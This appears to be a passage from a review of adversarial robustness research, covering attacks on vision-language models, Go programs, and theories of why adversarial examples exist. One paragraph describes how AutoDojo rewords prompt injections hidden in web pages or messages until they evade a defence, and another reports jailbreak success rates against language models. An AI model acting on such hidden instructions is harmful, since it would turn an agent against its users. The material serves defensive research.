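*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model. The first has an ordinary encoder. The second, FARE-LLaVA, has an encoder fine-tuned in this way on ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255. The third, Delta2-LLaVA, had adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, first when its encoder learned from web images and again when the whole model learned to follow instructions. Under attack, the ordinary version scored an average of 1.0 on four tests of captioning and question answering,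 FARE-LLaVA scored 20.1, and Delta2-LLaVA scored 61.5.

So briefly fine-tuning an encoder recovers part of the benefit, while full adversarial training recovers much more but takes far more computation. Both robust versions lose some accuracy on unaltered images. When choosing among thirty labels for each of 200 unaltered photographs, they were right 61.5% and 62.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model.

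### Spending more computation on each answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer chains take more computation. A defender could use longer reasoning instead of adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that it made OpenAI's models more resistant to many text attacks. With altered images, however, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as reasoning increased to the highest level tested.

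McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked picture. In one experiment, they told each model to trust a written description over the picture. For example, the prompt could say that a soccer ball is round, while a PGD attack altered the image to make the model answer "cube". They increased the computation by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of PGD steps the attack needed over twelve such tasks, with a very large perturbation budget of 64/255.

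| Model | Steps without the description | Steps with it given once | Steps with it given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The repeated text helped the most robust model far more than the others. At a smaller budget of 16/255, it also helped FARE-LLaVA, raising the number of steps needed from 18.8 to 27.2, and no attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded within 100 steps. But needing more steps does not necessarily make a model robust, since an attacker can keep going. When the attack on Delta2-LLaVA succeeded at the large budget, it had visibly given the ball the shape of a cube, so "cube" was not an entirely unreasonable answer.

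A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool several models. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the gains of the two robust models were statistically significant. That overstates the contrast a little, because the gains of LLaVA and FARE-LLaVA differ by only three points, or six images. Much larger models without adversarial training provide better evidence. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained half a point and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained five, so size doesn't seem to substitute for robustness. A model built for long reasoning gained significantly from thousands of extra words of thought only after the researchers had made its image encoder robust.

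Extra computation at answer time therefore seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

### Why text is different

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that embedding. But a small step along the gradient leads to a point between token embeddings, which no text can produce. An attacker has to replace whole tokens instead, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different passages of 20 tokens.

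The gradient can still roughly guide the choice of replacement tokens. If g is the gradient at a token's embedding e, replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by about g·(e′ − e). Token embeddings are far apart, so this linear estimate is often wrong, and an attacker who uses it has to run the model to check the most promising replacements. Other attacks don't use gradients and instead have a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary sentences.

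When a chatbot's user is the attacker, the attack doesn't need to be hidden from the user, so there is no natural limit on how far the text may differ from some original. Without that limit, defenders have no simple set Δ of allowed changes to train on or prove anything about. The inner maximisation is also slower for text than PGD is for an image, which makes it harder to run a strong attack at every training step.

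*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, each with its own objective, much as Robey and colleagues had proposed for images. It then tests the defender with three established attack methods that adapt to the model they attack. These succeeded 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% of the time against the original model, and 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of the time against the defended one. The most successful method uses gradients and often produces unreadable text, while the training had concentrated on readable attacks. The defence greatly reduced all three success rates, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success, and none of the methods tested was new.

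Defences that filter text have a more basic weakness, which is that an attacker can always adapt to the latest version. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests protections against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent will read. It rewords the hidden instructions until they get past the defence being tested. Training a detector on these rewordings improves it, but the attacker can then run the same search against the improved detector. Adapting attacks in this way has become easier now that AI agents can devise them.

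CaMeL and ROPE, the two defences that held up best in *AutoDojo*, restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a rule might require the account number for a payment to come from the user and never from an email. Such a rule can hold even when the model has been fooled, so it protects the system without making the model more robust. It doesn't protect against a false answer that involves no tool.

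### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go ought to be easier to defend than models that handle images or text. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. There is also no reason for robustness to reduce ordinary skill, since both mean winning games.

Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games, though the attacker would lose to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into letting it surround a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights or gradients. Strong human players learned to use the same strategy without a computer.

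Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other.
- They also trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network, in case the convolutional design was to blame.

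A Go program plays better when it examines more positions before each move. The table gives this number, called visits, because it strongly affects the results. KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
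| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attackers used much less computation than the programs they beat. The one in the first row used 6% as much, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. Four of the five attacks in the table were again versions of the ring attack. A person can defend against all four in the same way, but a program that had learned to stop one version still lost to the next.

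After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program at the same number of visits. Adversarial training therefore made attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness behind them. The results for images are similar, with training against one norm giving only partial protection against others.

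Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from an opponent that plays exactly as it does. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. No defence published since then seems to have solved the problem in Go.

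## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Defences for image classifiers and Go-playing networks have made attacks harder to find but have not stopped them. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Better methods could remove the weakness if it comes from how people build and train networks, but some of it may be permanent if it comes from the data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions or the limits of computation.

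### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. When a model weights and sums its inputs, thousands of tiny changes to them add up, as in the cat-and-dog score. Designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train.

If this is right, networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights and so make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network for handwritten digits and gave the altered images to two simpler models. On images that both got wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds only near a few stored points, chose the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time. It still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those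 wrong answers was 1.2%, while its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

The greater success of multi-step attacks suggests that linearity can't be the full explanation. A linear model can also be robust if it relies on a few strong inputs. Linearity explains how faint patterns add up, but not why a network relies on so many of them.

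### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that networks rely on faint patterns because the patterns work. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone. Tsipras and colleagues had invented a problem with useful but fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that real images contain them:

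1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image, and use a small targeted attack to make the network choose it.
3. Relabel the image with that class. A person sees a dog with the label "horse".
4. Train a new network on these altered and relabelled images only.
5. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the attack had added only meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing about real horses.

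| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, all images of a class get the label of one other class, so every dog might be labelled "horse". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs horses. The trained network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the attack must have added patterns that help to identify real horses.

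Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the data as well as the training method. On this account, adversarial examples will persist as long as training rewards only accuracy, but a classifier that ignored the fragile features could avoid them.

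### Replies to the experiment

An attack might also add faint traces of robust features to an image. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set when trained on the random-label images, so some of the 63.3% may come from such leakage. When trained on the shifted-label images, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the shifted-label result is better evidence for fragile features.

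Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without an attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the test set. Wallace attributes this to the labels leaking information about the first network, which the second one partly copies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the second network is copying features, and that this would not help on real images unless the features were useful. This is a good reply, because a new network can't learn anything useful from some attacked images.

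In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images by pushing one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten similar networks at the correct one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on its target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment, a network trained on PGD's images reached 23.7% accuracy on real images, while one trained on the new images reached 2.5%. A network therefore also has weaknesses of its own that are unrelated to useful patterns.

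Nakkiran showed one way such weaknesses can arise, using the task of telling nearly black images from nearly white ones when 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. A deep network was robust after one epoch of training, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted almost every label, a change of 0.01 made it fail on nearly all test images.

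Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They had claimed that fragile features cause some adversarial examples, so fixing a network's other faults would not prevent them all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops this distinction between examples that depend on fragile features and those that don't, and uses it to explain why adversarial training and ordinary training on "robust" images produce networks that differ in robustness.

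Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose another source of vulnerability inside the network. A layer often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. If a layer stores "fur", "wing" and "wheel" in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, raising "wheel" by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference, and Stevinson and colleagues found that it was enough to cause vulnerability in synthetic problems. They present it as an addition to the other explanations.

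### Rare errors that are always close by

In spaces with many dimensions, a classifier can make almost no errors and still have an error near every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. Yet PGD, restricted to the inner sphere, found an error at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

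Gilmer and colleagues proved that this holds for any model that makes some errors. If the model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

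The limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Its simpler design computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, and it makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. Every weight was in this range when the model was trained on 50 million points. With one million, most were outside it, but they averaged out so well that the model made no errors on 20 million random points. An attacker can still find an error by moving a point towards an axis whose weight is outside the range.

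### A proof that covers every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors on clean inputs. Their argument is easiest to follow on a sphere of radius 1:

1. Take a class, say "cat", whose region covers at most half of the sphere. The other classes then cover at least half.
2. Of all regions that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within a distance ε of it. This is an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a ball has the least surface for its volume.
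3. With many dimensions, even a hemisphere has almost every point near it. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, and nearly all points lie close to the equator.
4. Nearly every point in the cat region is therefore close to another class.

On a globe of radius 1, 55% of the surface is either in the southern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, less than one seven-millionth of the surface is more than 0.1 from the corresponding hemisphere.

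Images fill a cube rather than a sphere, because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. There, the share of a class that is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over all possible images. If U is 1, the formula gives 99.3% for ε = 1, for any classifier whose region for the class fills at most half of the cube.

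### Why photographs may escape the proof

For real images, U is far greater than 1. If a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would fill 1/2^3072 of the cube, so U would be at least 10^924. The formula would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 26, which is 52 times the usual ℓ2 budget. Real photographs are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when U is 1.

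Shafahi and colleagues also showed that extra dimensions need not make a problem harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This made an ordinary network much easier to fool, but they proved that the best possible robustness, relative to the length of the image vector, stays the same. The behaviour of adversarially trained networks was consistent with this result. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values were also much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than their size. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because every problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the norm and the perturbation budget.

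Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) modelled photographs more realistically by assuming that a smooth generator turns a list of standard normal random numbers into an image. For any region that holds half of the probability, at least 99% of such lists are within a distance of 2.33 of it, however long the lists are. If the generator stretches distances only a little, the resulting images are also close to images generated from that region. But a smooth generator that produces cats and dogs also produces images halfway between them, and real photographs may not include such images.

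Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the proofs' assumptions by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. As resolution rose, each class filled an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most of the proofs assume. According to earlier work by Pal and colleagues, robust classifiers can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in such a small share. Yet the networks, even those with improved robustness, became easier to fool as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also doubts that the sphere argument alone explains practical adversarial examples.

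### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

A robust classifier might exist and still be out of reach. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a classification problem with three properties:

- A modest number of examples contains enough information to pick out a robust classifier.
- A fast algorithm can learn an accurate but fragile one.
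- No fast algorithm of a broad type can learn a robust one, even against small changes.

The broad type is the statistical query algorithm, which learns about the data only through approximate averages. Most standard learning methods, including versions of gradient descent, are of this type.

In a simple example of such problems, each image carries its label twice, once in a single faint pixel and once as an encrypted message repeated so often across the image that small changes can't destroy it. Someone with the key can read the label robustly, but a learner without it sees only noise in the message and relies on the pixel.

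This differs from the hardness of min-max problems, because the difficulty is in finding the robust pattern at all. But there is no evidence that the content of photographs is hidden in this way. People recognise a dog by its shape, which small changes leave intact, and adversarially trained networks learn some of the same shapes. The theorem shows that a robust classifier can exist even if there is no practical way to learn it, but it doesn't establish whether this is true for images.

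### How many parameters does smoothness need?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected robustness with network size. A network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(n × d / p)

Fitting the examples takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. A network with a hundredth of that number must be at least about ten times steeper somewhere. The theorem has several conditions:

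- The inputs come from a distribution on which every smooth function is nearly constant, such as a high-dimensional bell curve, or from a mixture of not too many of these.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits them more closely than it could without fitting the noise.
- The output varies smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.

The proof is a counting argument. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L hardly varies over random inputs, so it matches n noisy labels with probability of only about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them can be expected to match only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

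For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, and some robust networks already have twice that many weights. For ImageNet, n × d is about 180 billion, which is 180 times the number of weights in Wang and colleagues' billion-weight network. If photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, the number of weights required shrinks in proportion.

The law is consistent with the finding that robust training needs larger networks. But it gives only a minimum network size, and a network that reaches it isn't necessarily robust. The law also concerns the steepest slope across all inputs, while an attacker needs a steep slope near a particular image. It doesn't apply to networks whose training ends before they fit the noise in the data.

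### Classes that spread in almost every direction

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples result from the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class. For a given class, they studied the set of all images that the network places in that class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90%.

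They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

The ratio is 10 when ten directions have equal variance, but it falls to 3.6 if one has a variance of 9 and the others 1. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it underestimates the dimension when the true value is high.

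| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that an undefended network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The two numbers in the headline comparison, 3,060 and 20, come from different measures of dimension, but the gap is huge on either measure. On ImageNet, the images that a standard network assigned to one class spanned over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. For CLIP, the images matched to a string of random letters had about as high a dimension as those matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

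A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any image, so a small change could reach it. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified case. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a cube with D, and R is its root-mean-square radius, the average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With d = 20 and a large R, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random points. In the simulation, it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. That is a distance of about 7, still 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget, so the simplified case shows that the distance shrinks as the ellipsoid gains dimensions but doesn't produce a real adversarial example.

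### What the 18 networks show

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an undefended one to the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. As they predicted, more robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions, and random images were further from those regions. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In a few of the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, the search turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

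The correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training could produce both. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension directly, and doing so would be the most informative next experiment.

The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072, so samples found after a short move from noise are still mostly noise and have a similar dimension. Dimension and distance may therefore not be independent measurements. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because they typically give the correct class only 60–70% probability on ordinary test images. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave similar distances, which partly addresses the concern about sampling but not the one about the threshold.

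### Predictions that several explanations share

Many of the facts that people cite for one explanation also fit another:

| Observation | Explanations that predict it |
|---|---|
| Attacks transfer between networks | Linearity; fragile features |
| Robust training costs clean accuracy | Fragile features; too few parameters |
| Larger networks are more robust | Too few parameters; rare errors in high dimensions |
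| A short step turns noise into a chosen class | Linearity; high-dimensional class regions |
| Untrained networks have adversarial examples | Linearity; high-dimensional geometry |

Goodfellow and colleagues made the fourth observation in 2014, before Salvatore's explanation. With one gradient step, they altered random noise so that a network classified it as a chosen CIFAR-10 class, and succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. They attributed this to linearity.

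Overfitting and geometry alone give no reason to expect the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels. Fragile features can't explain Nakkiran's attacks, which taught a new network almost nothing. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that networks with random weights are also vulnerable. Fragile features can't explain this either, since these networks have learned no features. Adversarial examples therefore probably have several causes, and removing one may leave the others in place.

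### What human vision shows

People seem to be both accurate and robust, although they misread some attacked images in Bartoldson's study. This is strong evidence against any claim that every accurate classifier of photographs must fail on nearly every image at the usual perturbation budgets.

Human vision is weaker evidence about worst-case robustness. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system or ask someone to label 10,000 tiny variations of one image, so people have mostly faced attacks computed on networks. Such transferred attacks often fail against robust networks too. Measured human robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, as is a network's measured robust accuracy. The comparison also favours people because their judgement defines the correct label.

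People may see some of the patterns that mislead networks but give them little weight when naming an object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people had to guess the label that a machine would give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

Even if human vision is as robust as it looks, this doesn't show that a network can become robust by training on 50,000 labelled still images. People learn to see over years, from moving, three-dimensional scenes and from handling objects.
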